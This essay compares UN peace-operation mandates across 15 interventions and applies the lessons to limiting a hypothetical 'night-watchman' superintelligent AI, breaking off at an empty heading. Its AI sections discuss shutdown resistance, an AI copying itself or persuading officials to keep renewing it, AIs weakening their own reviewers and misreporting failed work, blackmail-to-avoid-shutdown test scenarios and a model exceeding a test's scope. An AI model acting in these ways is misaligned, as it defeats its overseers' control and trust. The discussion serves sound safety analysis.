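The interventions in Somalia, Bosnia and Gaza are well known partly because they went badly, so they are a poor guide to how often mandates grow. Researchers have also counted the tasks in UN mandates across many missions, including little-known ones.

### Who adds the tasks?

UN mandates have become much longer. In 1964 the Security Council described the Cyprus force's job in one paragraph, while its mandate for a recent mission in the Central African Republic runs to 14 pages. In Di Salvatore and colleagues' dataset of UN peacekeeping in Africa from 1991 to 2017, the five oldest missions started with an average of 5.8 tasks, and the five that began in the 2010s started with 20.8. Part of the increase comes from more detailed wording, since resolutions that once mentioned "security sector reform" now often list the army and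 the police separately. But the newer missions also worked on reconciliation and economic development, which none of the earliest ones did.

Hellmüller, Tan and Bara (2023), in *What is in a Mandate?*, counted the tasks given to 113 UN missions worldwide, including political missions with few or no troops. The average rose from 7 in the 1990s to 12 in the 2000s, then fell to 9 in the 2010s. The two datasets seem to differ on the 2010s mainly because they cover different missions. The large African operations were given more and more tasks, but by then the UN was setting up more envoys and small political offices than peacekeeping forces. Secretary-General António Guterres said "Christmas is over", referring to mandates overloaded with tasks, known as "Christmas tree" mandates.

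A common explanation for long mandates is that officials want them. Before the Council creates a mission, the UN's permanent staff, the Secretariat, usually recommends a list of tasks, and more tasks can mean more posts and a bigger budget. In 2015 a high-level UN panel complained that the Secretary-General's reports "drive large mandates with often formulaic mandate tasks".

Oksamytna and Lundgren (2021), in *Decorating the “Christmas Tree”*, tested whether the Secretariat was asking for far more than governments wanted. If it was, the Council should have dropped many more of the proposed tasks than it added. For 19 missions created between 1998 and 2014, the Secretariat proposed 238 tasks. The Council kept 212 (89 per cent), dropped 26 and added 24 of its own, for a total of 236.

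The two bodies wanted somewhat different things. The Council dropped 12 per cent of the proposed peacebuilding tasks, which include slow, expensive work such as reforming courts, but only 6 per cent of the traditional peacekeeping ones. It added tasks such as protecting civilians, which can require troops to fight. UN officials were more cautious about force, probably because they expected to be blamed if it went wrong. Among the governments that drafted the resolutions, the United States was the most likely to drop tasks and the least likely to add any. It also paid about 28 per cent of the peacekeeping budget, compared with less than 6 per cent for France, the other main drafter.

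Oksamytna and Lundgren conclude that the Council has been the main body shaping modern peacekeeping. Their figures only partly support this. The Secretariat proposed 26 tasks that had never appeared in a mandate before, and the Council accepted 20 of them. The Council introduced about seven new tasks itself, so roughly three-quarters of the new tasks came through the Secretariat. But new tasks made up 29 per cent of the Council's additions and only 11 per cent of the Secretariat's proposals. Secretariat officials also try to anticipate what the permanent members will accept, so the documents don't show who first wanted a task.

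Bureaucracy was at most partly responsible for the growth of interventions. Officials proposed longer lists of tasks over time, but governments approved nearly all of them. According to NYU Center on International Cooperation's *Managing Peace Operations* (2025), the UN strengthened its peacekeeping department in the 2000s, after missions had already been growing in number and size. So at least some of the bureaucracy's growth resulted from governments ordering more missions.

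Much of the growth also seems to have come from the Council giving new missions more tasks at the start, since Hellmüller and colleagues found that more than 60 per cent of missions had no change of mandate after their first year. The most extreme exception was the UN mission that went to the Congo in 1999, which received new tasks in seven of its 11 years.

These counts have two large gaps. They cover only what a mandate's text requires, so they miss growth by interpretation. For example, Bosnia's High Representative gained the power to make laws even though Annex 10 did not change. The counts also give every task the same weight, from running an information campaign to protecting civilians by force. In Libya, NATO relied mostly on one authorisation to protect civilians, and used it to help bring down a government.

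### Fifteen mandates compared

The table compares 15 of the interventions on the features that seemed most likely to keep a mandate narrow. Outside review means review by a body other than the intervener and its principal.

| Intervention | Agreed end state | Expiry rule | Main interpreter | Outside review | Dependence on others for money and troops | Outcome in tasks, powers and time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
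| South West Africa, 1920–90 | None | None | South Africa | World Court, which South Africa defied | Low | Governed the territory almost as its own; stayed 70 years |
| Somaliland, 1950–60 | Independence | Ten years, fixed | Italy | Advisory | Low | Full powers from the start; left five months early |
| Congo, 1960–64 | Vague | None at first | Secretary-General | Court opinion on costs | High | Tasks and powers grew greatly; left after four years |
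| Cyprus, since 1964 | None that both sides accept | Renewable | UN | None | High, but cheap | Job changed in 1974; few powers; still there |
| Lebanon, since 1978 | Vague | Renewable until 2025, then fixed | UN | None | High | Tasks grew in 2006; few powers; due to end after 48 years |
| American-led force in Somalia, 1992–93 | Handover to the UN | None | American commanders | None | Low | Tasks stayed small; left after five months |
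| UNOSOM II in Somalia, 1993–95 | Vague | Renewable | UN mission and Council | Inquiry, after the fighting began | High | Tasks and use of force grew, then shrank; left after two years |
| Rwanda, 1993–94 | Peace agreement | Renewable | UN headquarters | Inquiry, five years later | High | Tasks and powers stayed narrow; could not stop the genocide |
| Aouzou Strip, 1994 | Libyan withdrawal | 40 days | Little to interpret | None | High | One task; left on time |
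| Bosnia's High Representative, since 1995 | Disputed | None | High Representative | Courts reviewed laws but not dismissals | High | Powers grew greatly; still there |
| Eastern Slavonia, 1996–98 | Return to Croatia | Two years at most | UN administrator | None | High | Broad powers from the start; left on time |
| Kosovo, since 1999 | None | Continues by default | UN mission | Advisory | High | Full powers, now mostly unused; still there |
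| East Timor, 1999–2002 | Independence | Renewable | UN administrator | Weak | High | Full powers from the start; left almost 16 months late |
| Libya, 2011 | None | None | Intervening governments | None | Low | Grew from protecting civilians to regime change; ended after seven months |
| Gaza, since 2025 | Undefined reforms | End of 2027, unless renewed | Unsettled | None | High | Broad powers, mostly unused so far |

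An agreed end state has the best record of keeping interventions bounded. Somaliland, East Timor, Eastern Slavonia and the Aouzou Strip all had one, and in all four the intervener left on time or no more than about 16 months late. Rwanda's government and rebels had also agreed on how their war would end, but extremists on the government's side were preparing a genocide. In Western Sahara, Morocco and the independence movement accepted a referendum that the UN planned to hold in 1992, but they never agreed on who could vote, and the UN mission was still there in August 2026. An agreed end state therefore seems to work only when the parties that could block it are willing to let it happen or too weak to stop it.

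Renewable mandates have limited interventions much less than their drafters might have hoped. The Cyprus force is still in place after more than 60 years despite its expiry clause, while the operations in the Congo and Libya began without one and ended fairly quickly. The fixed limits in Somaliland and Eastern Slavonia worked better because extra time was either unavailable or strictly limited. President Clinton's promise about Bosnia shows how weak a deadline can be when those who set it can easily change it. In 1995 he said that American troops in the NATO-led force would stay for about a year. NATO then replaced that force with another planned to last 18 months, and in December 1997 Clinton replaced the deadline with benchmarks. NATO did not hand the job over to the European Union until 2004.

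Those who interpret a mandate seem to read it in favor of what they already want. Bosnia's High Representative and the governments that bombed Libya interpreted their mandates to do more, but American commanders in Somalia interpreted theirs to avoid disarming the militias. UN headquarters read the Rwandan mandate so narrowly that Dallaire could not raid an arms cache. Letting the principal decide what the mandate means does not fully solve the problem, because the Security Council stretched its own earlier wording when it ordered the arrests in Mogadishu.

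None of the 15 interventions had an outside body with general power to overrule the intervener and make it obey, so we can't tell from them whether strong review would work. Weak review clearly did not stop a determined intervener. The International Court of Justice dealt with South West Africa repeatedly over more than 20 years, and South Africa stayed anyway. In Kosovo, the mission could ignore its reviewers or abolish them. In Somaliland, the UN's advisory council may have helped restrain Italy, but Italy also wanted the UN's approval.

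Dependence on others for money and troops limited some interventions. UNOSOM II gave up forcible disarmament when governments would not supply soldiers for it. But governments mostly notice large costs, and the missions in Cyprus and Kosovo, which also depend on others, have lasted for decades partly because they are now cheap. In Rwanda, dependence made the mission much worse, because Belgium could withdraw the force's best-equipped troops just as the killing began.

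Two factors not in the table explain much of what it shows. The first is whether the intervener wanted to stay. Italy and the American commanders in Somalia wanted to leave and faced few external limits, while South Africa had strong reasons to keep South West Africa. The second is whether somebody was ready to take over. Croatia had a working government impatient to run Eastern Slavonia, and the Timorese had an elected one. A successor can still fail, as the understaffed UN mission did in Somalia and the new government did in Libya.

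### Dates, end states and institutions

Scholars of state-building generally distrust fixed exit dates. Their best argument is that a date depends on how long the intervener's voters will support the mission, and has no connection with whether the police can keep order. A fixed date also lets armed groups know how long they have to wait. Richard Caplan's edited volume *Exit Strategies and State Building* (2012) treats exit as a gradual process, with a mission handing over some tasks early and perhaps leaving a smaller successor behind. Simon Chesterman's *You, the People* (2004) puts more weight on candour, arguing that a transitional administration should admit that foreigners hold the power, and be clear about its political goal and how it will transfer power to local people. The administration in East Timor met that standard better than the one in Kosovo.

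Supporters of fixed dates can reply that whoever judges whether an end state has been reached often has a reason to say it hasn't. This problem looks worse in light of Caplan's later book, *Measuring Peace* (2019), which finds that international organisations are often bad at assessing whether a peace will last. If they cannot measure the condition for leaving, a condition-based exit may come to depend on repeated guesses about risk, and staying usually looks safer.

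The cases suggest that an end date is most useful when the parties have already settled what will happen on it, as in Somaliland and Eastern Slavonia. Clinton set a deadline for Bosnia without a comparable settlement, and NATO did not know who would keep the peace after a year. A deadline can also push governments to reach a settlement, as the American deadline for the UN force in Lebanon was meant to do, but this is much riskier because the mission may have to leave before they reach one.

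Roland Paris objects to leaving quickly for a different reason. In *At War's End* (2004), he examined 14 missions that began between 1989 and 1999 and argued that elections and market reforms can restart a conflict if they come before the institutions that should contain it. In Angola, for example, the rebel leader Jonas Savimbi rejected his defeat in the 1992 election and went back to war. Under Paris's alternative, "institutionalization before liberalization", interveners would build courts that can settle election disputes, a reliable police force and rules that reward moderate parties before holding competitive elections.

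Angola is strong evidence against treating an election as an exit. Bosnia's first post-war election, in 1996, also strengthened the nationalist parties that had fought the war. But Bosnia gives less support to the rest of Paris's argument, because nationalists kept winning even after High Representatives had spent years imposing new institutions. Paris's approach would also require a longer mission with broader powers, and the mission would probably decide when the institutions were ready. Kosovo's "standards before status" policy had the same weakness. Postponing a national election for a year or two to create a working court seems sensible, especially if people can vote for local governments in the meantime. Postponing it indefinitely would remove one of the few ways local people can push the intervener out.

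### New trustees or shared sovereignty

James Fearon and David Laitin argue in *Neotrusteeship and the Problem of Weak States* (2004) that some governments are too weak to police their own territory, and that planning to hand security back to them within a few years is often unrealistic. Ordinary peacekeeping deals with this badly because each country would rather another paid and took the risks. Fearon and Laitin would let a country with a strong interest in the result lead each operation, under better international supervision. They would also have the local state pay a growing share of the cost of governing itself, which would force it to learn to collect taxes and give the intervener a way to measure progress toward leaving.

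The tax proposal is the most attractive part, because it ties the exit to something a state has to be able to do anyway. The proposal for a lead country is more worrying, because a country that cares enough to pay for the intervention may also want to stay, as South Africa did. Fearon and Laitin want supervision to prevent this, but the supervisors would need a way to remove the lead country, which neither the League nor the UN had in South West Africa. Bain's objection about consent would also apply.

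Stephen Krasner's *Sharing Sovereignty* (2004) proposes securing consent through a contract. A recognised government would agree to let outsiders help run a particular institution, such as a court or a fund for oil revenue, possibly for an indefinite period. The country would keep its own government, and the outsiders would have no authority over anything else. Liberia later accepted an arrangement of this kind, and from 2005 foreign experts had to co-sign spending at several state bodies. The programme ended in 2010, after the country had qualified for extensive debt relief, a goal that was easy to verify and that the government badly wanted to reach.

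But a government that consents to an intervention can later withdraw its consent. Guatemala invited a UN-backed commission to help prosecutors investigate corruption, and in 2015 the commission's work helped bring down a president. The commission was narrow and lawful, but the next president, whom it also investigated, could end it simply by refusing to renew its mandate, and it closed in 2019. Trusteeship tends to have the opposite weakness, since the people it governs may be unable to end it even when they have good reason to. Krasner's approach still seems much safer for a narrow job in a country with a working government, but it is little help where no government can sign the contract or where the government is attacking its own people.

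### Reform by review and by budget

UN reform proposals increasingly favour narrow mandates with planned exits. The UN's 2025 mandate review recommended expiry clauses in new resolutions, shorter texts, and no new tasks unless governments supplied the resources or explicitly cut other tasks, according to IISD, a sustainable development research institute. The last recommendation could help peacekeeping the most, because most missions already have expiry dates, but a government that wants to add a task to a mandate rarely has to remove one.

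The mandate review covered the whole UN, so it left open what peace operations should do. A related set of reform proposals also put off the question, and Global Observatory's *The UN80 Proposals on Peace and Security* (2025) criticised the Secretary-General for this. He answered in a separate review of peace operations, dated 22 July 2026 and submitted to member states on 20 August, according to UN Peace Operations (2026). It contains 15 priorities and 47 recommendations. The Institute for Security Studies' *UN peace operations review may struggle to deliver for Africa* welcomes its call for time-bound objectives, clear end states and resources that match the tasks. The review recommends that missions concentrate on politics and security, where the UN has an advantage over other organisations.

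Guterres added a stricter condition when he presented the review on 26 August, saying that the UN should send peacekeepers only where there was a peace agreement or at least a robust ceasefire, because "we cannot keep peace when there is no peace to keep" (from the transcript of the United Nations' *Informal meeting of the plenary to hear a briefing by the Secretary-General*). This would keep peacekeepers out of wars they cannot stop, although Rwanda would have met the condition in 1993. But Guterres also said that the share of conflicts ending in a peace agreement was the lowest in decades, so the condition would exclude many of the people who most need protection. It would also make peacekeeping look more successful by leaving it with easier cases.

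Guterres wants other agencies to take over work they can do better, and thinks regional organisations or coalitions may sometimes have to enforce peace. These changes could narrow UN mandates without shrinking the total intervention. The Institute for Security Studies criticises the review for not settling who should carry out enforcement and counter-terrorism. If willing governments take on this work, they may have more freedom to interpret their own mandates than a UN commander would.

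The review may not change much by itself. It has no mechanism to follow up its recommendations, and a new Secretary-General takes office in January 2027. The high-level panel of 2015 is a discouraging precedent, because the International Peace Institute's *Ten Years after HIPPO* (2025) finds many of the panel's recommendations still relevant.

Funding shortfalls have already changed peace operations much faster. In 2025, member states' late and missing payments forced missions to cut spending by 15 per cent and send home a quarter of their uniformed personnel. Security Council Report attributes the arrears largely to the United States, which has also been pressing the Council to close missions it considers ineffective. The UN mission in the Yemeni port of Hodeidah closed at the end of March 2026, largely because the United States thought it had "outlived its usefulness", according to Security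 Council Report's *In Hindsight* (2026). The political mission in Somalia, by contrast, was due to close on 31 October under a two-year transition that the Council had agreed on in 2024 and the Somali government supported.

The governments that oversee Bosnia treat unmet benchmarks as a reason to keep the High Representative, but the United States could treat them as a reason to withdraw peacekeepers from Abyei, an area that both Sudan and South Sudan claim. The United States said its future support would depend on the two governments making progress on demilitarising the area, restarting joint security talks and setting up a joint police service. The threat of withdrawal gives the governments a reason to cooperate if they value the peacekeepers. But Sudan is in a civil war, and the people of Abyei could lose their protection because of failures they cannot influence.

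Closing a mission quickly can do harm, but it is easy to blame the closure for too much. The Institute for Security Studies argues that ending the UN's political mission in Sudan in 2023 created a security vacuum that led to widespread violence against civilians. However, the war had begun in April, the Security Council did not end the mission until December, and a civilian mission could not have stopped either army.

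These closures are evidence that a powerful principal can shrink interventions that depend on it. They are weaker evidence that it will choose the right ones to shrink, because across-the-board cuts also affect useful missions and one government's priorities have influenced many of the decisions. Other Council members have worried that some withdrawals are moving faster than local conditions allow.

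### Why the cases are hard to compare

Fifteen cases are too few to separate the effects of five features. If each feature were either present or absent, there would be 32 possible combinations, and at least 17 would not appear in the table. Several entries also depend on judgement. Kosovo's UN mission could count as growing, because of the powers it claimed in 1999, or as shrinking, because it gave up most of its work after 2008.

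The politics of a conflict affects both the mandate and its chances of success. A narrow mandate may end on time because the conflict was nearly over when the Council wrote it, as it was in the Aouzou Strip. Governments may save broad mandates for countries where the state has collapsed, which would make broad mandates look worse than they are. Hellmüller and colleagues found that the UN was more likely to send peacekeepers after the parties had signed a peace agreement, and less likely to create missions with tasks such as promoting good governance or free media in countries allied with a permanent Council member.

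Kosovo and East Timor are the closest thing here to a controlled comparison, because the UN had almost the same powers in both. The mandates differed in their end states and expiry rules, and the outcomes differed as one might expect. But Indonesia had accepted losing East Timor, while Serbia never accepted losing Kosovo, and that could explain the outcomes just as well as the mandates do.

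## Applying the evidence to an AI with a narrow mandate

The founders of a night-watchman AI would have one advantage over the Security Council, because they could build some limits into the machine as well as write them into its mandate. But they would have less room for error. The UN has run dozens of peace missions and survived its failures, whereas the founders might not get a second attempt if a superintelligent AI went wrong.

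### Authority that lapses

*A night-watchman ASI as a first step toward a great future* would let the major powers retire the AI only by consensus, which works like the reverse veto that keeps the UN mission in Kosovo open. Suppose four of five major powers decide that the AI interprets its duties too broadly. If the fifth benefits from that interpretation, perhaps because the AI has been restraining a rival, it can keep the AI in place by refusing consent. The same rule covers changes to the AI's duties, so the four could not narrow the mandate either.

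The night watchman would be even harder to remove than the Kosovo mission. Governments can cut that mission's budget without the Council's agreement, but the night watchman might earn its own money and would have orders to stop any shutdown outside the agreed procedure.

The founders could reverse the default, so that the AI's authority lapsed on a set date unless the powers renewed it. But if renewal also required consensus, a government planning an invasion could block it and attack as soon as the authority lapsed. Anyone who wanted to build a forbidden ASI would also know when to start. Unanimity is therefore a bad rule both for ending the AI's authority and for renewing it. If renewal took four votes out of five, no single power could end or preserve the authority alone. The powers could also let the authority lapse in stages, starting with the use of force, so that after a failed vote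 the AI could still detect an attack and warn people.

South Africa stayed in South West Africa for more than 20 years after the UN ended its mandate, so the founders of an AI would want its abilities to end when its authority does. Its data centres might shut down unless several governments supplied new codes every month. This works only if the AI cannot obtain the codes itself, run copies of itself elsewhere or persuade officials to keep renewing, which may be the easiest of the three. Renewals of UN missions became routine partly because the Secretary-General, whose staff run the missions, recommended them. An AI that supplied most of the world's warnings of war would have much more influence over the vote than the Secretary-General does, so somebody else should write the case for and against renewal.

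### A separate interpreter and separate systems

Bosnia's High Representative decided the limits of his own powers. The night watchman AI would do the same if it resolved ambiguities in its mandate by simulating a panel of people. A court of real people with AI advisers would be safer, provided the night watchman had to wait for the court's ruling before relying on a new interpretation.

The behaviour of current AIs is a reason to be strict about the court's independence. Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* reports that when AIs launch their own reviewers, they sometimes write instructions that lead to much less critical reviews. They also sometimes describe failed work so convincingly that a reviewer believes it succeeded, occasionally even when the reviewer was told to look for that kind of cheating. The court would therefore need to choose its own advisers, write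 their instructions and see the original evidence instead of the night watchman's summary.

A separate interpreter can also be too restrictive. UN headquarters, which was separate from the force in Rwanda, read the mandate as forbidding Dallaire's raid. The court should therefore have a duty, which officials in New York lacked, to warn the principals when the mandate is too weak.

Splitting the night watchman into separate systems for deciding, checking and acting would help more if the systems make different mistakes. If two checkers each miss 10 per cent of improper actions and their mistakes are unrelated, only 1 per cent of improper actions get past both. If the checkers share a blind spot, perhaps because one company trained both on the same data, the figure could still be 10 per cent. *Returning to ARC*, a post about alignment research, gives a reason to expect shared failures. It reports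 that even optimists think monitoring will break down once people cannot recognise malicious behaviour even when someone points it out, and that this breakdown "seems highly correlated across different methods".

The peace operations offer only weak support for separating the power to decide from the power to act. The High Representative had no troops, but NATO-led soldiers seized the Bosnian Serb transmitters when he asked. The UN's administrator in Eastern Slavonia controlled both the military and civilian parts of the mission, and still left on time. Separating the two powers helps when the bodies that hold them disagree, so the founders should have one country build the system and a rival country build its checker.

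### Resources held by others

UNOSOM II gave up disarming Somali militias by force when governments would not send it troops. The founders could keep similar control over an AI if other people owned its chips, power stations and weapons and could withhold them. Letting the night-watchman AI trade in the world economy would remove this limit, one of the few that sometimes worked on peacekeeping missions. It would be safer for the AI to own nothing and receive a fixed allotment each year. However, the AI would then improve itself more slowly, and the night-watchman proposal relies on that self-improvement to let countries build better AI of their own.

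An AI that depends on outside suppliers can lose their support when it most needs it, as the UN peacekeeping mission in Rwanda did when Belgium withdrew its troops during the 1994 genocide. Having several suppliers, each able to keep the AI detecting attacks on its own, could reduce this risk, but each supplier would then have less control over the AI.

Low cost is another difficulty. The UN forces in Cyprus and Kosovo have lasted partly because they are cheap, and an AI might cost very little compared with a war. The United States left Somalia after 18 Americans died in one battle, but an AI would have no soldiers to lose, so voters would not have that reason to ask whether it was still doing the right job.

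### An end state that outsiders can verify

Everyone knew who would take over in Somaliland, East Timor and Eastern Slavonia. The night-watchman proposal instead leaves the long-term future open, so that people can decide later, with better advice. This is philosophically sensible, but it would put the AI in much the same position as the UN in Kosovo, which had to keep order while the parties disagreed about what came next. A power that expected to lose from the eventual settlement would have a reason to keep the AI in place indefinitely.

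The founders could choose a more modest end state than settling the world's future. For example, they might end the AI's watch for engineered viruses once several countries had shown in public trials that they could vaccinate their populations within a set number of weeks. They could end its audits of other AIs once a treaty organisation had done the same work for five years and outside inspectors had confirmed the results. Both conditions would be hard to meet, but people could tell when they had been met, whereas "existential security", the broader aim of the night-watchman post, has no such test.

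The AI should not certify its own success. Even if it had no wish to stay, its training might have penalised it heavily for missing a threat and hardly at all for unnecessary caution. It would then behave like the officials who keep renewing quiet missions because others will blame them if they end one and war follows.

### Emergency powers

The Council took 18 days to answer the Secretary-General's request for a stronger response in Rwanda. An engineered virus might leave only hours to respond, so an AI would need some authority to act before its principals could meet. The temporary authority to stop killings suggested above for Rwanda could also work for an AI.

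False alarms would be a serious problem. Suppose an AI assesses 10,000 suspicious situations a year and wrongly declares an emergency in 0.1 per cent of them, while a real emergency happens once a decade. In ten years it would declare about 100 false emergencies and one real one. Its standing authority should therefore cover only actions that do little harm if it is wrong, such as holding a shipment of laboratory equipment for three days. Anything more drastic should require permission from its principals, who should rehearse so that they can give or refuse it within hours.

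The principals may still understand the danger and refuse, as the Council did when it cut the force in Rwanda. An AI that could override them in that case could also override them when they were right.

### Minimising a risk or keeping it below a limit

The wording of an AI's goal can matter as much as its subject. Suppose there is a 1 per cent risk each year of a catastrophe that kills everyone. Inspecting the laboratories that handle the most dangerous viruses would cut the risk to 0.1 per cent. Watching everybody all the time would cut it to 0.05 per cent, but would greatly reduce freedom.

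An AI told to minimise the risk would take both measures, because any reduction serves the goal, which does not include freedom, but an AI told to keep the yearly risk at or below 0.1 per cent would stop after the inspections.

| Measures in force | Yearly risk | Risk over a century | AI told to minimise | AI told to stay at or below 0.1% a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1% | 63.4% | Adds inspections | Adds inspections |
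| Inspections | 0.1% | 9.5% | Adds surveillance | Stops |
| Inspections and constant surveillance | 0.05% | 4.9% | Looks for more to do | Does not reach this stage |

The threshold has a serious downside. In a world of eight billion people, a difference of 0.05 percentage points in the annual risk of everyone dying amounts to an expected four million deaths a year. Some people would accept constant surveillance to avoid that. The threshold lets the founders choose openly between the surveillance and the risk instead of leaving the choice to the AI.

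Small changes in wording or circumstances could also undo the limit. If the founders asked for a risk of no more than 5 per cent over a century, inspections alone would leave it at 9.5 per cent, so the AI would have to impose the surveillance. The same would happen if a new technology raised the yearly risk under inspections to 0.12 per cent. And if the AI had to be almost certain that the risk was below the threshold, it might never stop gathering information and adding precautions, and so behave much like the AI that minimises risk.

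A threshold for the goal therefore needs a separate limit on the means. The founders could list the measures the AI may use and require it to report back if those measures are not enough. UNITAF's commanders in Somalia did something similar when they protected the food and left disarmament to others, although the work they left undone was still dangerous.

### Penalties for side effects

Researchers have also tried to make an AI avoid large effects without listing every forbidden measure. In *Conservative Agency via Attainable Utility Preservation* (2020), Alexander Turner, Dylan Hadfield-Menell and Prasad Tadepalli subtract a penalty from the AI's reward whenever an action changes what the AI could achieve if it had other goals:

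R′(s, a) = R(s, a) − λ × [ Σᵢ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)| ] / [ Σᵢ Qᵢ(s, ∅) ]

Here R(s, a) is the ordinary reward for taking action a in situation s, and ∅ means doing nothing. Each Qᵢ measures how well the AI could pursue some other goal afterwards, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. Taking the absolute value penalizes the AI for becoming more capable as well as less capable, which discourages it from gathering power.

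Suppose there are two other goals, and the AI could score 10 on each if it did nothing. Disabling an invader's missiles earns a reward of 5 and changes those scores to 9 and 11. Seizing the invader's power grid earns 6 and changes them to 30 and 10. The total changes are 2 and 20, so after dividing by 20, the penalties are 0.1λ and λ. If λ is 2, disabling the missiles nets 4.8 and seizing the grid nets 4, so the AI leaves the grid alone. If λ is 1, they net 4.9 and 5, so the AI seizes the grid.

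The method worked in small simulated worlds, where agents avoided breaking objects or disabling their off switch even though the researchers had chosen the other goals at random. Turner, Neale Ratzlaff and Tadepalli later used a single randomly generated goal to reduce side effects in a more complex game.

It has several weaknesses as a limit on a peacekeeper:

- It treats doing nothing as harmless. Stopping a war is a very large effect, so a strong penalty could produce an AI that watches a genocide.
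- It measures the AI's abilities, which are only a rough guide to other people's freedom. A surveillance system could change everyone's life without making the AI much better at its other goals.
- Stuart Armstrong pointed out that an AI could build a second agent to do the forbidden work while its own abilities stayed the same.
- The AI's existing abilities are part of the baseline. In the example, an increase of 20 costs 1λ when the AI starts with a total of 20, but only 0.1λ when it starts with 200. The more power the AI has already gained, the less it pays for the next increase.

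Later researchers dealt with some of these problems. Victoria Krakovna and colleagues rewarded agents for keeping possible future tasks achievable, and tried to avoid giving them a reason to interfere with events they had not caused. Parisa Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues had agents consider how their actions would affect what others could do, which is closer to protecting freedom. But this work mostly used simple agents with an explicit reward function. Today's most capable models learn their behaviour from text and several kinds of training, and nobody knows how to insert such a function into one and be sure it governs everything the model does.

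### Corrigibility and self-protection

Corrigibility is an AI's disposition to accept correction, modification and shutdown from those entitled to order them. Giving an AI a harmless goal is not enough to make it corrigible. An AI that wants to prevent war cannot do so after someone switches it off, so it has a reason to resist shutdown even if it does not fear death. In *Corrigibility* (2015), Nate Soares and colleagues examined a proposal to adjust the AI's rewards so that it does not care whether anyone presses the off switch. Such an AI would not try to stop people from pressing the switch, but it would also have no reason to keep the switch working.

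*The Off-Switch Game* (2017), by Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, suggests that an AI might accept shutdown because it is unsure what people want. Suppose an AI thinks there is a 60 per cent chance that an action is worth +10 to people and a 40 per cent chance that it is worth −10. Acting immediately has an expected value of 2. If people know the true value and can stop the AI, letting them decide has an expected value of 6, because they will allow the action only when it is good.

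But if people decide wrongly 40 per cent of the time, waiting is worth only 2, and the AI gains nothing by it. In this example, the AI has a reason to defer only while people are wrong less often than it is. If it becomes 95 per cent sure that the action is good, it will ignore people who are wrong more than 5 per cent of the time. A superintelligent AI could therefore become less corrigible as it became more competent, unless it valued human control for some reason besides accuracy.

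An AI night watchman with a duty to protect itself would have to accept a shutdown that followed the agreed procedure and resist every other attempt, so it would have to judge who was entitled to give the order. In September 1960 the Congolese government split into rival factions, and an AI in a similar situation might have to choose between two leaders who both claimed the right to cast the same country's vote. In Bosnia, Christian Schwarz-Schilling treated attempts to create a domestic review of his decisions as attempts to undermine the peace agreement. An AI could sincerely reach a similar conclusion about reviews of its own decisions, and it might have much more power to enforce it.

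The founders could reduce the conflict by taking the duty of self-protection away from the AI. Human guards from several countries could protect its data centres, while the AI reported any tampering but did not resist it. The founders might also treat shutdown differently from modification. A thief who gives the AI new orders is more dangerous than one who turns it off, so the AI could refuse unauthorised orders by going idle. However, an aggressor could then disarm the world's peacekeeper by capturing a few buildings. That risk seems better than having an AI whose job includes defeating people who try to stop it, but the choice depends on how likely each failure is.

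### Evidence from current models

Developers already write documents that resemble mandates. In September 2026, Microsoft published a 37-page draft code of conduct for its AI models (Revell, 2026, *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount*). Its overriding objective is that people must keep meaningful control over AI, and it forbids models to try to evade human oversight (Woollacott, 2026, *Microsoft's new code of conduct promises more control over AI development*). A model must also accept shutdown, and must fail a task rather than work around the rules (THE Journal, 2026, *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control*).

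That last rule is a good one for an AI with a narrow mandate, because it means an unfinished job doesn't justify new powers. It would also have stopped Dallaire from raiding the arms cache, so it needs to be paired with a duty to report. But Microsoft was not yet using the code in training when it published the draft. It planned to issue a revised version towards the end of 2026 to guide its models from 2027.

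Recent incidents show why a mandate's wording is not enough. The UK AI Security Institute asked Claude Mythos 5, a model made by the AI company Anthropic, to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in nine of 43 runs the model went beyond the intended scope of the test and affected real people and organisations. The testers had deliberately allowed internet access and disabled the model's cyber safeguards, so the rate is a poor guide to ordinary use. The test is still a clear example of a model using broad means to carry out a narrow task.

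Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes this incident and three others partly to poor operational security and partly to two faults in the models, "willingness to take harmful actions in pursuit of a narrow task" and motivated reasoning. Interveners in peace operations also showed motivated reasoning when they tended to interpret their mandates in favour of what they already wanted to do.

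Whether training can correct such faults depends on how well good behaviour in training carries over to new situations. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) tested this on older Claude models with fictional dilemmas in which an AI could, for example, blackmail an engineer to avoid being shut down. When they trained Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 similar scenarios in which the AI behaved well, its rate of misbehaviour fell only from 22 to 15 per cent. When the examples also included good reasons for behaving well, the rate fell to about 3 per cent, and with more such examples it fell to about 1 per cent.

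The researchers matched that result with a much smaller and very different dataset, in which the model advised people facing their own ethical dilemmas. The model trained on this dataset also did better on a broader alignment assessment. Training directly on cases like the test mainly improved results on that test and did not reduce misbehaviour in separate audits. This suggests that training an AI on many disputes about the limits of its mandate may be less useful than teaching it why it should stay within them.

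The training that worked best gave the model broad ethical principles, but a night watchman is supposed to leave most ethical questions to people. An AI that understands why war is bad may also understand why poverty and bad government are bad, and conclude that it should do something about them. Developers could make respect for other people's decisions one of the principles they teach, but it would need to outweigh the others when a war seemed likely.

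Other results are less encouraging. In OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?*, training a model on documents about well-behaved or badly behaved AIs before the final stages of its training made little difference to its scores on realistic chat and agent tests. Kutasov and colleagues found that documents and stories about good behaviour did help, and that the improvement lasted through later training, so the effect probably depends on the model, the documents and the tests. In December, Lindsey (2026) wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 is also much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, which will make it harder for an overseer to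 notice when a model is reasoning its way to a wider mandate.

*Training for Alignment* (Gao and Wolitzky, 2026) presents an economic model of a principal who can train an agent in only some situations and hopes that the agent's preferences will shift everywhere else. The best training generally over-corrects, prescribing behaviour more extreme than the principal wants. If an AI tends to intervene too much, its trainers would teach it to intervene too little in the situations they can rehearse. But in the model the agent follows its training exactly in those situations, so an AI trained this way might fail to act in the emergencies its founders had foreseen.

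Gao and Wolitzky also use "corrigibility" in a different sense, for preferences that training can easily change. They find that this flexibility helps the principal when the possible biases are known and include full alignment, but can otherwise do harm. An AI that is easy to reshape is therefore not necessarily safe.

### Where the analogy breaks

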